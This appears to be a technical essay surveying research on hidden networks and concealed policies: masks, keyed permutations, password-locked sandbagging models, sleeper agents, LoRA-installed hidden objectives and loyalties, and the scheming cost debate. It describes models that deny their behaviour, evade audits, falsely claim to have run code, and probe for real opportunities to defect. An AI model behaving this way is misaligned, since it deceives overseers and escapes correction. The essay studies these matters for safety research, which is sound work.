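Like reordering, keeping some of an untrained network's weights and setting the rest to zero can produce a skill that the weights never learned. The list of weights to keep is called a mask, and the weights that remain form a subnetwork.

Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, searched for good masks with the edge-popup method. It gives every weight a score, trains the scores by gradient descent while leaving the weights fixed, and keeps the highest-scoring share in each layer. In a Wide ResNet-50 with 69 million weights, each set at random to plus or minus a constant, they kept 30% of them. The subnetwork reached 73.3% accuracy on ImageNet, the same as an ordinarily trained ResNet-34 of about the same size. Training all the weights of the Wide ResNet-50 gave 78.1%.

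Recording which 30% of the weights to keep takes about 0.88 bits per original weight, or 61 million bits in all. All of the subnetwork's information about ImageNet is in those bits, because the weights themselves are random.

Ramanujan and colleagues explain why a good subnetwork should exist with a simple probability argument. Let $q$ be the tiny chance that one random subnetwork happens to perform well, and $S$ the number of subnetworks. If their chances were independent, the probability that none performs well would be

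$$(1-q)^S.$$

$S$ grows so fast with the size of the network that this probability approaches zero. Subnetworks overlap, so their chances aren't independent, but *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Malach, Yehudai and colleagues, 2020) shows rigorously that, for any target network with bounded weights, a random network with twice as many layers and enough neurons in each almost certainly contains a subnetwork with nearly the same output on every input of limited size.

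The main idea is to provide so many random connections that some are close to each weight the target needs. In a simplified version, the target needs a weight of 0.37, and the candidates are random numbers between −1 and 1. Each has a 1% chance of being within 0.01 of 0.37. With 500 candidates, the chance that none is close enough is about 0.7%. The mask keeps a suitable candidate and removes the others.

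Later proofs need much smaller random networks because they approximate each target weight with the sum of several random weights instead of looking for a single one that matches. Twenty random numbers have about a million subsets, and one of them probably has a sum very close to the target. *The Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Multi-Head Attention Mechanisms* (Otsuka, Chijiwa and colleagues, 2025) extended the proofs to attention and to transformers without normalisation layers. A large enough random transformer of this kind contains a close copy of any smaller one with a similar structure, whatever the smaller one has learned.

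Christopherson, Colgrove and colleagues (2026) point out in *Double-Scoring* that finding the subnetwork is the harder part. Edge-popup requires someone to choose in advance how many weights to keep in each layer, and a poor choice can ruin the result. Their variant uses the scores to set that number. On photographs of clothing, it removed 81% of a random network's weights and left a subnetwork that was 82.7% accurate. Random masks that removed 90% of the weights scored about 9%, no better than guessing among the ten classes, so the accuracy came entirely from the choice of mask.

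*Slot Machines* (2021) describes a search that gives each connection eight fixed random values and chooses one, which takes three bits per connection. A six-layer network assembled this way was more accurate on CIFAR-10 than the same network trained normally.

Kumar, Luo and Sellke (2024), in *No Free Prune*, provide a way to account for such choices. They define a network's effective number of parameters, up to constants and logarithmic factors, as

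$$p_{\text{eff}} \approx \mathbb{E}\,\lVert\mathbf{m}\rVert_1 + I(\mathbf{m};\mathcal{D}).$$

The first term is the expected number of weights that the mask $\mathbf{m}$ keeps. The second is the mutual information between the mask and the training data $\mathcal{D}$, which measures how much the mask reveals about the data. This second term is zero for a mask chosen at random without using the data, but it can be large for a mask found by training. A mask that keeps one weight in twenty can hold up to 5.7 bits for each weight it keeps.

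Their theorem is about masks and how smoothly a network can fit noisy data, but the same accounting of information makes sense for reorderings too. An ordering found by matching contains information about the task, unlike a random key generated before training.

### When a host contains a second network

A one-time pad, a cipher with a separate shift for each letter, raises the same problem. The letters QXJM turn into LION with one set of four shifts and into BEAR with another. Someone who can choose the shifts freely can get any four-letter word. Asking which word the letters contain therefore makes sense only if the sender and receiver agreed on the shifts before the sender wrote the message.

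Reorderings and masks give a similar freedom. If any reordering counts as a key, the CIFAR-100 network contained a CIFAR-10 classifier, a house-number classifier and presumably many others that no one has tried to extract. Saying that a host contains a second network is informative only if the key is short and was fixed before training.

A key chosen before training can't contain anything learned from the task. A short key gives some assurance even to people who don't know when it was chosen. If a 256-bit key turns a host into a good CIFAR-10 classifier, they can be fairly sure that most of the skill is in the weights. If the key specifies an arbitrary ordering of millions of weights, it could hold much of the skill itself, so they need to know whether it was chosen before training.

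| Construction | Source of the weights | Source of the arrangement or selection | Bits for the arrangement or selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyed permutation | Training on both tasks | Random key, fixed first | A few hundred in total |
| 180M tiered language model | Training with the key | Random key, fixed first | About 47,900 in total, as published |
| Reordered CIFAR-100 network | Training on another task | Matching to a CIFAR-10 network | 13.7 per weight for any ordering of a layer with 36,864 weights, more in larger layers |
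| Subnetwork of a random Wide ResNet-50 | Random numbers | Training on ImageNet | About 0.88 per weight |
| *Slot Machines* network | Random numbers | Training on the task | 3 per connection |

In the first two constructions, the skill is in the weights, so we can learn something about how storing a second network affects the host by measuring how much worse the host performs. In the other three, most or all of the skill is in the selection or arrangement of the weights. For example, a CIFAR-100 host performs just as well after someone finds an ordering of its weights that recognises CIFAR-10 pictures, because the weights in their original order are unchanged.

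### The NP-completeness theorem

Guo and colleagues also proved a theorem about how hard it is to find out whether a revealing permutation exists. They call the problem EXISTS-PERM. Given a network $h$, labelled examples $(\mathbf{x}_i, y_i)$, a loss $\ell$ and a threshold $L$, is there a permutation $\pi$ for which

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(h_\pi(\mathbf{x}_i), y_i\big) < L\,?$$

They proved that this problem is NP-complete. It is in the class NP because a computer can quickly check a proposed permutation by running the network on the examples, and it is at least as hard as every other problem in that class. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no algorithm can solve every case in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

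The proof converts 1-in-3-SAT, a logic puzzle already known to be NP-complete, into a question about reordering weights. The puzzle has true-or-false variables and clauses of three terms, each of which is a variable or its negation. The task is to decide whether some assignment makes exactly one term true in every clause.

For a puzzle with $n$ variables, Guo and colleagues use a linear model $h(\mathbf{x}) = \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}$ with $n$ weights, of which $k$ are 1 and the rest −1. A weight of 1 means the variable in that position is true, so reordering the weights changes which $k$ variables are true. Each clause becomes a training example with an input of 1 for each plain variable, −1 for each negated one and 0 for each absent one. The correct output is always −1.

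A true term adds 1 to the model's output and a false term subtracts 1. With $t$ true terms, the output is

$$t - (3 - t) = 2t - 3,$$

which equals −1 only when $t = 1$. If every clause has exactly one true term, the loss is zero. If any clause doesn't, the output for that clause is off by at least 2, and the mean absolute error over $m$ clauses is at least $2/m$. With $L = 2/m$, a suitable permutation exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution with $k$ true variables. Asking the question for every $k$ from 0 to $n$ solves the puzzle.

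One example has four variables and two clauses, ($v_1$, $v_2$, $v_3$) and (not $v_1$, $v_3$, $v_4$). The corresponding inputs are (1, 1, 1, 0) and (−1, 0, 1, 1). With $k = 1$, the weights start as (1, −1, −1, −1), which makes only $v_1$ true. The outputs are −1 and −3, so the second clause fails. Moving the 1 to the second position makes only $v_2$ true and both outputs −1, which solves the puzzle.

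A second proof covers classification. The linear model has the weights 1 to $n$, and the examples test which of two weights is larger. Finding a good permutation then solves another NP-complete problem, which is to order $n$ items so that they satisfy a list of rules, each about the cyclic order of three items.

### What the theorem doesn't show

Guo and colleagues' NP-completeness proof concerns the worst case. It uses linear models built from logic puzzles to show that some combinations of network, examples and threshold are hard. It doesn't establish how hard the problem is for a ResNet50 trained on photographs. Their conclusion that detecting a hidden network is computationally infeasible therefore goes further than the proof, as does the summary "NP-hard to detect" in the forum post *[Linkpost] TrojanNet*.

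Malach and colleagues point out that, under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm can always find the best subnetwork of a random network. Edge-popup still finds masks that select good subnetworks in typical cases, because it doesn't have to find the best one for every possible dataset.

Guo and colleagues' own matching experiment solved some cases of EXISTS-PERM. With the threshold set at a 10% error rate on CIFAR-10, matching found a suitable permutation for two of the three hosts. Matching required a separately trained CIFAR-10 network, but the inspector in their scenario knows the secret task and could train one.

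Those two answers are also false alarms, since neither host held a hidden network. EXISTS-PERM is the problem of deciding whether any permutation works, while an inspector needs to know whether someone trained the host with a particular kind of key. A strict threshold would reduce false alarms. For CIFAR-100, it would have to lie between the jointly trained network's 7.16% error and the reordered network's 9.4%. A better reordering method might close that gap.

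Restricting the question to short keys removes most of the false alarms, but the theorem no longer applies. An inspector could in principle try every key. That is impossible in practice with 256 bits, but a password with only 40 bits of randomness would take about a trillion trials. The difficulty of this search depends on the length of the key, not on NP-completeness.

Cryptographic security would require much more, including evidence that the problem is hard for almost every randomly generated key and that no shortcut avoids the search. Guo and colleagues acknowledge one shortcut, since a second set of batch-normalisation numbers stored in the host shows that it has a second task. El Feghali and colleagues say that they have no cryptographic proof for tiered models. They also found that the neurons their key moves tend to have smaller weights after private fine-tuning. Given the number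 of moved neurons, ranking neurons by weight size identified roughly half of the moved ones. The ranking didn't show which neurons the key swaps with each other, but it gave some information about the key without any search through permutations.

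## What a second policy costs when training learns it without a weight key

A concealed policy needs no weight key, because the model uses the same weights in the same order for its ordinary and concealed behaviour. How much the second policy reduces performance varies enormously. Small language models that learned English in two unrelated vocabularies had a loss 0.154 nats higher than models with one vocabulary. Large models fine-tuned to misbehave on a cue often did about as well on ordinary tests as before. The difference seems to depend on whether the second behaviour needs its own copy of the model's skills.

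### English in several vocabularies

A language model treats text as a series of numbered tokens. Howe and Wingate (2026), in *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*, built a vocabulary of $V = 16{,}384$ tokens and cloned it, which gave the model $c$ vocabularies for the same language. Token $t$ of the original has the number

$$t + jV$$

in vocabulary $j$, counting from zero. If "apple" is token 500 in the first vocabulary, it is token 16,884 in the second. Each vocabulary supplied an equal share of the training text.

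The model looks up each input token's embedding, a list of numbers, in a table. Another table turns the last layer's output into a probability for each possible next token. Every vocabulary has its own rows in both tables, and all rows start out random. The embeddings of tokens 500 and 16,884 are therefore unrelated at first, although the two tokens mean the same thing and occur in the same contexts. The model could learn to treat them alike and use one set of features for all its text, but otherwise it has to learn English $c$ times.

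Howe and Wingate trained models with about 1 million to 1 billion weights on roughly 131 billion tokens each. A model with 14.7 million weights and one vocabulary reached a loss of 3.932 nats. With two vocabularies, the loss was 0.154 nats higher, so the typical probability of the correct token was about 14% lower. With four, the loss was 0.310 nats higher and the probability about 27% lower.

A shortage of text can't explain these gaps, since with two vocabularies, each still had about 65 billion tokens, or thousands for every weight. Adding vocabularies also makes the model larger, because each one adds rows to the tables. The same design with eight vocabularies has 73.4 million weights. But the layers between the tables stay at 6.3 million weights, and all the vocabularies share them.

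More vocabularies also slowed training. A model with 41.9 million weights needed 5.0 times as many steps to reach a loss of 4.5 nats with eight vocabularies as with one.

Howe and Wingate then tried other material in the second vocabulary. When it contained Russian, or more English, the model learned the first vocabulary's English less efficiently than a model with one vocabulary. This loss of efficiency disappeared when the second vocabulary contained random tokens, even though they still made up half of the training text. The loss therefore comes mainly from structure in the second stream of data, presumably because learning that structure takes up capacity.

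### A cheaper solution that training missed

The 14.7M model could have avoided this penalty. In another experiment, Howe and Wingate gave matching tokens the same starting embedding in every vocabulary and let the embeddings change freely afterwards. With two or eight vocabularies, the model learned about as fast as the single-vocabulary model throughout training. They also copied the tables of a trained single-vocabulary model to make two, four or eight vocabularies. After 20,000 more steps, 2% of the original training, the model's loss had returned to its level before the copying.

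So the 0.154 nats is the loss added by the solution that gradient descent finds from a random start, not the minimum that a second vocabulary must add in a network of this size. This makes it a limit on effective capacity.

Even training on text that showed the vocabularies were equivalent often didn't help. Howe and Wingate mixed in passages written in one vocabulary and then repeated in another. The model learned to predict the second copy almost perfectly, with a loss below 0.04 nats, however many vocabularies there were. But the penalty on ordinary text remained with two vocabularies, and with eight it fell only when these translations made up about half of the training text.

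Adding a loss term that rewarded similar activations for the same passage in different vocabularies worked better, removing more than 80% of the cost with six or eight vocabularies. With two vocabularies, it removed none of the cost when each step compared 32 passages and about 43% when each step compared 512. No one knows why sharing is harder to find with two vocabularies than with eight.

Even in a larger model, with nearly a billion weights, two vocabularies still raised the loss by about 0.15 nats. But Howe and Wingate ran few experiments at that size, and they ran each vocabulary experiment only once. They acknowledge that the effect might disappear in larger models.

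### The same facts in two formats

Howe and Wingate also tested facts, which are easier to count than skills. They invented 15,000 people and gave each one details such as a birth date and an employer. A model with about 35 million weights read these details as short biographies, as questions and answers, or as both, with ten phrasings of each detail in each format. The scores for biographies are averages over three runs:

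| Training text | Facts recalled in biographies |
|---|---|
| Biographies only | 83.8% |
| Both formats, with a separate vocabulary for each | 51.5% |
| Both formats, with one shared vocabulary | 18.8% |

Both of the models that trained on questions and answers recalled nearly all the facts in that format.

The two formats contain the same facts, so a model could store each fact once and use it in either. But Howe and Wingate found that with separate vocabularies, no information passed between the formats, and the model had to store everything twice. The model did even worse with a shared vocabulary, although that should have made sharing easier. They conclude that the formats competed destructively for the same weights. Separate vocabularies also need larger tables, which may account for part of their advantage.

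A shortage of capacity doesn't fully explain the scores. With separate vocabularies, the model stored about 1.5 copies of each fact, nearly one from the questions and half of one from the biographies. The model trained only on biographies stored 0.84 of a copy. Either a fact takes more capacity to store in biography form, or biographies are harder to learn and gradient descent makes less progress on them when an easier format is present.

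### Behaviour that changes on a cue

All of these models learned their second task from scratch, but researchers who study concealed policies usually fine-tune an already trained model to behave differently when given a cue.

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, fine-tuned models with about 7 billion weights to give weak answers unless the prompt contained a password. This password is ordinary text, and unlike a weight key it leaves every weight in place. The training data pair each plain question $x$ with a weak model's answer, and pair questions inside the password with a strong model's answer:

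$$D = \{(x,\; y_{\text{weak}})\} \;\cup\; \{(\text{password} + x + \text{password},\; y_{\text{strong}})\}.$$

Greenblatt and colleagues mainly wanted to know how easily someone without the password could recover the hidden ability. Their ceiling for recovery is the locked model's own score with the password, so it doesn't show how much the lock lowered performance. Measuring that would require comparing the locked model with one that learned only the strong answers.

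Locking worked less well when each subject area had its own password. Those models scored lower with the password and higher without it, especially when the areas were hard to tell apart, such as difficulty levels of mathematics problems. A more complicated condition for using the same skills can evidently reduce performance.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, compared two locked models with the original they came from, Llama 3.3 70B, which has 70 billion weights. One had a narrow lock, meant only for programming tasks. The other had a broad lock, which made it imitate a model with 8 billion weights on tasks of every kind. The team tested the original separately for each comparison:

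| Test | Original | Narrow lock, with password | Original, second test | Broad lock, with password |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking exercises | 55% | 50% | 56% | 46% |
| Programming (BigCodeBench) | 50% | 54% | 48% | 51% |
| Graduate-level science | 38% | 35% | 41% | 32% |
| School mathematics | 99% | 99% | 98% | 86% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 80% | 81% | 82% | 62% |
| School science | 92% | 92% | 92% | 75% |
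| Data-science programming | 22% | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| *Average* | 62.3% | 61.0% | 61.9% | 52.6% |

The average was 1.3 points lower with the narrow lock. That difference could easily be chance, because the original model's score on data-science programming differed by six points between the two tests.

The broad lock lowered the average by 9.3 points, but probably not because the model lacked capacity. On MMLU, this model scored 58% without the password and 62% with it, while the original scored 82%. It is unclear from these scores whether the missing knowledge is gone or the password fails to bring it out. Taylor and colleagues later built another model with a broad lock and trained it to match the weak and strong models' full probability distributions. They report that this model imitated the weak model better without degrading the original's abilities, so the large drop may have come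 from the earlier training method.

In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues trained "sleeper agents", models that behave harmfully when given a cue. The cue can look as harmless as the current year in the system prompt, the instructions that come before a user's message (*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, 2026). *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) reports that the sleeper agents' scores on tests of knowledge, reading and logic changed by 1–6%, with some rising and others falling. These changes don't show a consistent loss, but they are large enough that a loss of a per cent or two would be hard to detect.

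### How small a change is enough

Most of the newer models with hidden objectives use LoRA adapters. For a weight matrix $W$ with $m$ rows and $n$ columns, LoRA freezes $W$ and trains two thin matrices whose product it adds:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA.$$

$B$ has $m$ rows and $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $n$ columns, and $\alpha$ is a fixed scale. The adapter's rank is $r$. Training adjusts $r(m+n)$ numbers instead of $mn$. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a rank of 32, that is about 262,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

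Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, trained rank-32 adapters on Qwen3-8B to change its behaviour when a system prompt implied that no one would review the answers. With such a prompt, one model stopped warning users about obvious dangers and another agreed with faulty arguments. Without it, both behaved well. Each adapter has about 87 million parameters, roughly 1.1% as many as the model. Training took about 7,200 examples and at most two and a half hours on one GPU.

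For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country. They trained a rank-64 adapter to install the behaviour and a second adapter to stop the model from admitting to it. If the first adapter covers all the matrices in every layer, it has about 830 million parameters, or 1.2% of the model's size.

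Much smaller adapters can also change a model's behaviour broadly. *Emergent misalignment* is harmful behaviour that spreads to many topics after fine-tuning on a narrow one. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports that a rank-1 adapter on a model with 32 billion weights produced more of it than adapters of rank 8, 32 or 64. This behaviour doesn't depend on a cue, and smaller models didn't show the effect. A rank-1 adapter for the 32-billion-weight model has at most about 8 million numbers, less than 0.03% of the model's weight count. An adapter that small can hardly contain a new set of skills, so it must mostly redirect what the model can already do.

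### What hidden objectives cost the model

Few of these projects measured how much the second policy harmed the host model. Wang and colleagues reviewed eleven earlier projects and judged that only four fully reported a test of the model's knowledge. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, by Marks and colleagues (2025), is one of the best-known studies in this area, but according to Wang and colleagues it reported only how often the target behaviour appeared, so it provides no matched comparison.

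Sheshadri and colleagues tested three of their finished models on four instruction-following benchmarks. On average, the three kept 95.4% of the original model's score. They sometimes invented facts about themselves or went off topic, which Sheshadri and colleagues consider normal side effects of narrow fine-tuning.

Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* compares AuditBench models and several other fine-tuned models with their originals. Most did about as well on MMLU, but they followed instructions less well and had higher perplexity on web text. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the power of the loss, so their loss was also higher. One of the AuditBench models, which should reason before it answers, did so in the correct format only 56% of the time, down from 100%.

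Replies to the post dispute that this amounts to serious damage. An AuditBench developer points out that the team deliberately trained these models without reasoning. Another commenter argues that perplexity is a poor test for chat models, and that a model trained to flatter can be expected to follow instructions less exactly. In such cases, a lower score may reflect the new behaviour rather than a loss of ability.

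Wang and colleagues found that the loss in chat quality depends heavily on the fine-tuning method. They took 80 released models that each followed a hidden rule, for example about which cars to buy. These models had learned by imitating target answers, and their chat quality was 85.7% of the original model's. Wang and colleagues then retrained the originals on the same rules with DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, and this recovered a significant part of the lost quality.

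They also trained Llama 3.1 8B to give biased answers to medical questions when the patient had a certain sex, age or race. On a scale where the original model's medical accuracy is 100, DPO preserved 10 to 17 points more than imitation did. Shrinking the adapter after training helped further. If $W_0$ stands for the original weights and $\Delta W$ for the change the adapter makes, the reduced version is

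$$W_q = W_0 + q\,\Delta W, \qquad 0 \le q \le 1.$$

In one model with an age bias, medical accuracy rose from 82% to 97% of the original's as $q$ fell. At $q = 0.8$ the model still gave the biased answer about as often as with the full adapter. The bias became too rare to meet the team's threshold only at 0.6 and below. Much of the accuracy loss was therefore unnecessary, since a smaller change produced the same behaviour.

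*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports that models with a hidden loyalty diverged from their originals by less than 0.006 nats on ordinary conversations. The originals had up to 32 billion weights.

These comparisons all use the model before fine-tuning as the baseline, so the differences include every effect of fine-tuning. A better control would go through the same fine-tuning without the hidden behaviour. Kane and colleagues trained such controls. Each was trained on the same prompts as its partner, including the cue, but always with a good answer, and on only half as many examples. The team used the pairs to study how quickly further training brings out a behaviour, and didn't compare the pairs' benchmark scores in its main experiments. Running MMLU on those ten models would give a much cleaner estimate of how the hidden behaviour itself affects the score.

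### Copying skills or switching between them

A model that already has the necessary skills can get a second policy from a small addition. Suppose $f(x)$ gives the model's usual scores for possible answers to a prompt $x$. A cue-dependent policy can be as simple as

$$\text{scores}(x) = f(x) + s(x)\,\mathbf{v},$$

where $s(x)$ is 1 if the prompt contains the cue and 0 otherwise, and $\mathbf{v}$ is a fixed change to the scores. If the correct answer usually scores 3 and a harmful one 2, adding 2 to the harmful one when the cue appears makes it win by 4 to 3. Without the cue, nothing changes. In Qwen3-8B, one neuron has about 12,000 weights with which to detect a pattern and add something to the result. Real behaviours need more than one neuron, since a harmful answer has to suit the question, but most of the work of understanding the question and writing fluent text is still done once, in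 $f$.

A second vocabulary with random embeddings allows no such shortcut at first. The features that the layers learn for one vocabulary respond differently to the other's embeddings. Gradient descent improves the model's predictions in each vocabulary separately, so the model can end up with two sets of features for the same language. Each set must then fit into part of the layers' capacity, much as each of $K$ keyed image classifiers behaved as if it had $1/K$ of the capacity.

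Copying the starting embeddings gives the layers the same input from both vocabularies, so the model only has to track which one to answer in. With the same text and the same layers, the cost drops from 0.154 nats to almost nothing. This is the best evidence that duplicated skills, rather than the presence of a second task, account for the cost in Howe and Wingate's experiments.

The locked models also behave as if their skills are intact but switched off. Greenblatt and colleagues found that, on tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good example often recovered most of the hidden ability, even though one example can't teach a model to program. In a related experiment, Kane and colleagues let further training change only 5% of the available weights. Models with a behaviour hidden behind a cue began to show it without the cue sooner than control models learned it.

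Some cue-dependent policies are more than simple switches. To imitate a weaker model on every subject, a network has to learn something about that model's mistakes, which may be partly why the broad lock did more damage than the narrow one. If a policy needed knowledge the original model lacked, the network would have to store that too. But most of the hidden behaviours in these experiments, such as flattery, omitted warnings and deliberately poor code, use knowledge the model already has.

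The cue-trained models are also designed, even though no one rearranged their weights. Researchers chose the cue and supplied thousands of examples that tied the behaviour to it. They often added examples of normal behaviour so that little else would change. Half of the 6,000 conversations that Sheshadri and colleagues used for training, for instance, were ordinary. Such data make it easy for training to find a switch that does little harm to the host network.

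Kane and colleagues also studied two behaviours that no one is known to have trained on purpose. Gemma 3 27B expresses apparent distress after several turns of some conversations, and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes falsely claims to have run code. Neither model has a counterpart that went through the same training without acquiring the behaviour, so there is no baseline for measuring the behaviour's cost.

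## Whether the engineered results bound the cost of a learned concealed policy

Nobody has yet compared a model that learned a concealed policy in ordinary training with an otherwise identical model that didn't. The engineered hosts are the closest substitute, but it isn't clear that their costs bound the cost of a learned policy, partly because the argument about scheming involves two kinds of cost and experiments with hidden networks measure only one.

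### The cost argument

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the fullest version of this argument in *Scheming AIs*. A schemer has to reason from its long-term aim to the conclusion that it should do the task in front of it, while a model that simply wants to do the task can skip that reasoning. If training is sensitive to small differences in performance, it should favour the model that skips it.

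In Carlsmith's rough estimate, a schemer's extra reasoning takes up 0.1% of its computation. This assumes that the network can perform at most 10,000 steps of computation in a row for each input, and that the reasoning takes ten of them before any work on the task begins.

A schemer may also save weights, because almost any long-term aim can motivate scheming and training could settle on one that takes few weights to represent. A model that pursues honesty for its own sake has to represent honesty. Carlsmith assumes that at most 1% of a network with a trillion weights represents 10,000 concepts of that complexity, so each concept takes at most a million weights, or a millionth of the network. This overstates the saving, because a schemer also has to understand honesty in order to imitate it. It might save only the weights needed to single out a complicated concept as its aim. Fifty bits are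 enough to pick one concept out of $2^{50}$, which at one weight per bit comes to 50 weights in a trillion.

On these figures, the schemer loses a thousandth of its computation and saves at most a millionth of its weights. Carlsmith guesses that the loss matters more, which would make scheming a net disadvantage. He adds that larger influences, such as how early the developers stop training, could easily outweigh both differences.

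Evan Hubinger, who later led the work on sleeper agents, accepts that schemers compute more but expects training to produce them anyway. In his 2022 talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, he argues that the extra reasoning need not make the weights more complex, because a capable model already knows a great deal about the world, including how its developers train it. It can work out what they want each time it runs, so the answer is computed in the activations and doesn't have to be stored in the weights.

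Storage and computation are harder to separate than this suggests. Carlsmith points out that reasoning about when to act may need its own weights, and that a model could save computation by storing the conclusion "do well in training", which would then take up space. The two also overlap in a transformer because every layer runs for every token. A concealed check therefore uses attention heads and neurons that could have helped with the task, but it doesn't delay the next token. Extra reasoning takes extra time only when the model writes it out before answering.

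### Defenders and doubters

*The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* (2022) defends the cost argument by comparing an honest model with two designs for a deceptive one. A "checking" schemer stores the training task just as the honest model does, but first looks for a sign that it has left training. The post's example is the pair of factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that cryptographers published as a challenge. Because of the added check, this design needs slightly more storage and computation than the honest model.

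A "re-deriving" schemer stores only a simple aim and works out the rest each time, as in Hubinger's account. It saves storage and spends computation. If $S$ is the share of the weights that a model uses, $C$ the share of the computation, and $\kappa$ the importance of computation relative to storage, training favours this schemer over the honest model only when

$$\kappa\,(C_{\text{schemer}} - C_{\text{honest}}) < S_{\text{honest}} - S_{\text{schemer}}.$$

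With Carlsmith's figures, the bracket on the left is 0.001 and the right-hand side is at most 0.000001. The schemer wins only if $\kappa$ is below 0.001, meaning that a given share of the weights matters more than a thousand times as much in training as the same share of the computation. The post treats the true value of $\kappa$ as unknown. Its guess is that storing a useful fact usually takes fewer resources than deriving it again. It cites chess programs as loose support, since a few years of better search rules are worth an exponential increase in computing power.

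Hubinger doubts that anyone will want training to favour fast computation strongly. His evidence is double descent, in which a network's loss on new examples falls as the network grows, rises to a peak at about the size where it can just fit all its training data, and then falls again. The smallest network that fits the data would therefore be one of the worst. Carlsmith reports a reply from the researcher Rohin Shah that current language models don't fit all their training data. The post *getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* replies that a moderate preference for speed would do little harm. Developers could add one on purpose, and the post lists penalties on a network's size, its average number of computations or its depth.

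Without such a penalty, it isn't clear that slowness counts against a model. A reader of *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) asked how it could, except by lowering the reward. The author agreed that a penalty on long answers works through reward, but noted that a transformer's fixed depth also limits the number of sequential steps.

Models that write out their reasoning have strengthened the doubters' case. *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* (2025) considers DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a language model that learned to reason at length through reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. The post gives a 75% chance that, if such a model already began its reasoning with a short passage of scheming, as much reinforcement learning as R1-Zero received would not remove the passage, even with a mild penalty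 on length. Nobody appears to have run the experiment. But a commenter reports that an experimental OpenAI model spent long stretches of its reasoning guessing what would earn reward, and that its awareness of its situation increased during training. Such reasoning helps to earn reward and isn't scheming, but it does suggest that a good deal of reasoning about training can survive training.

The post nevertheless lowers its estimate of the chance of scheming, in the first AIs able to speed up alignment research tenfold, from about 25% to about 15%, for reasons unrelated to cost. It argues that reasoning models mostly think in ways they learned from human text, and that people trying hard to solve a mathematics problem are seldom plotting anything. Someone can therefore reject the cost argument and still expect most models not to scheme.

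### Three costs for the same host

Both sides talk about "the cost" of a second policy as if there were only one. Take one host network, one main task and one hidden function, and fix how well the hidden function has to work. Let $L(\theta)$ be the host's loss on new examples of the main task when its weights are $\theta$, and let $L_{\text{alone}}$ be its loss after normal training on the main task only. $H$ is the set of all weight settings in which the hidden function works well enough. The three costs are then

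$$
\begin{aligned}
C_{\text{least}} &= \min_{\theta \in H} L(\theta) - L_{\text{alone}}, \\
C_{\text{designed}} &= L(\theta_{\text{designed}}) - L_{\text{alone}}, \\
C_{\text{ordinary}} &= L(\theta_{\text{ordinary}}) - L_{\text{alone}}.
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $\theta_{\text{designed}}$ comes from a procedure built to install the function, and $\theta_{\text{ordinary}}$ comes from training that was not designed to teach the network the function but did.

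The designed weights belong to $H$, and the smallest loss in a set can't be larger than the loss of any one member. It follows that

$$C_{\text{least}} \le C_{\text{designed}}.$$

The same reasoning gives $C_{\text{least}} \le C_{\text{ordinary}}$. Either the designed cost or the ordinary cost could be larger, because each comes from just one member of $H$.

Any of the three costs can be negative, since normal training doesn't find the best possible weights. For example, the designed cost was negative for the image classifier that did better on CIFAR-100 when it also learned to read house numbers. The inequality still holds because all the costs have the same baseline.

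If the second vocabulary counts as the hidden function, the designed version of Howe and Wingate's two-vocabulary models has a lower cost than the ordinarily trained one. The second vocabulary added 0.154 nats under ordinary training, and copying the starting embeddings removed almost all of that. The least possible cost is therefore about zero or lower. Anyone who had seen only the version with copied embeddings would have badly underestimated the cost under ordinary training.

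The engineered results can also overestimate how much accuracy a host would lose to a learned policy. In the ten-key experiment, hidden copies of the host's own task lowered accuracy because the permutations kept them from sharing features. If someone instead trained a network on the same photographs with and without a small coloured mark in the corner, the network could recognise the marked pictures with the features it already had, and the loss of accuracy should be close to zero.

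An engineered result also bounds the least cost only for the hidden function that the engineers installed. A keyed network, which appears when someone rearranges the weights, belongs to a different set $H$ from a concealed policy, which appears when the model reads a certain prompt. How much we can learn about a concealed policy from a keyed network depends on how similar the two are.

### Where keyed networks and concealed policies differ

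A keyed network does nothing while the host runs. The host performs the same calculations as any other network of its design, so all of the measured cost comes from sharing weights. A concealed policy, however, has to do some computation on every input, at least to check whether to act. The keyed results leave out this computation, which Carlsmith considers the more important part of the cost, so in this respect they underestimate what a concealed policy costs.

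The two tiered language models allow a guess at the size of the omission. If their weights and training text contributed equally to the difference in loss between them, 1% more weights lowered the loss by about 0.0013 nats. If removing 0.1% of a model's computation has the same effect as removing 0.1% of its weights, it raises the loss by roughly 0.0001 nats. That is about a sixtieth of the loss gap corresponding to the tiered host's 6% of extra training steps, and none of the experiments so far could have detected it.

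Ten steps cover only the decision to behave well, though. Carlsmith expects a schemer to put more effort into checking whether it has a real opportunity, especially if developers keep staging false ones. He compares it to someone planning a coup in a police state whose officers constantly try to tempt people into one. A schemer has to check enough to avoid getting caught, but too much checking will make it do its task worse.

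On the other hand, the image-classifier results should overestimate the cost of a concealed policy, because the policy can use whatever features the host has learned and a secret image classifier can't. If a model writes secure code in most circumstances and insecure code in a few, nearly everything it has learned about programming serves both purposes. The adjustment is smaller for tiered language models, whose two networks already share most of their heads and neurons. Howe and Wingate's results also show that a model doesn't always share what it could.

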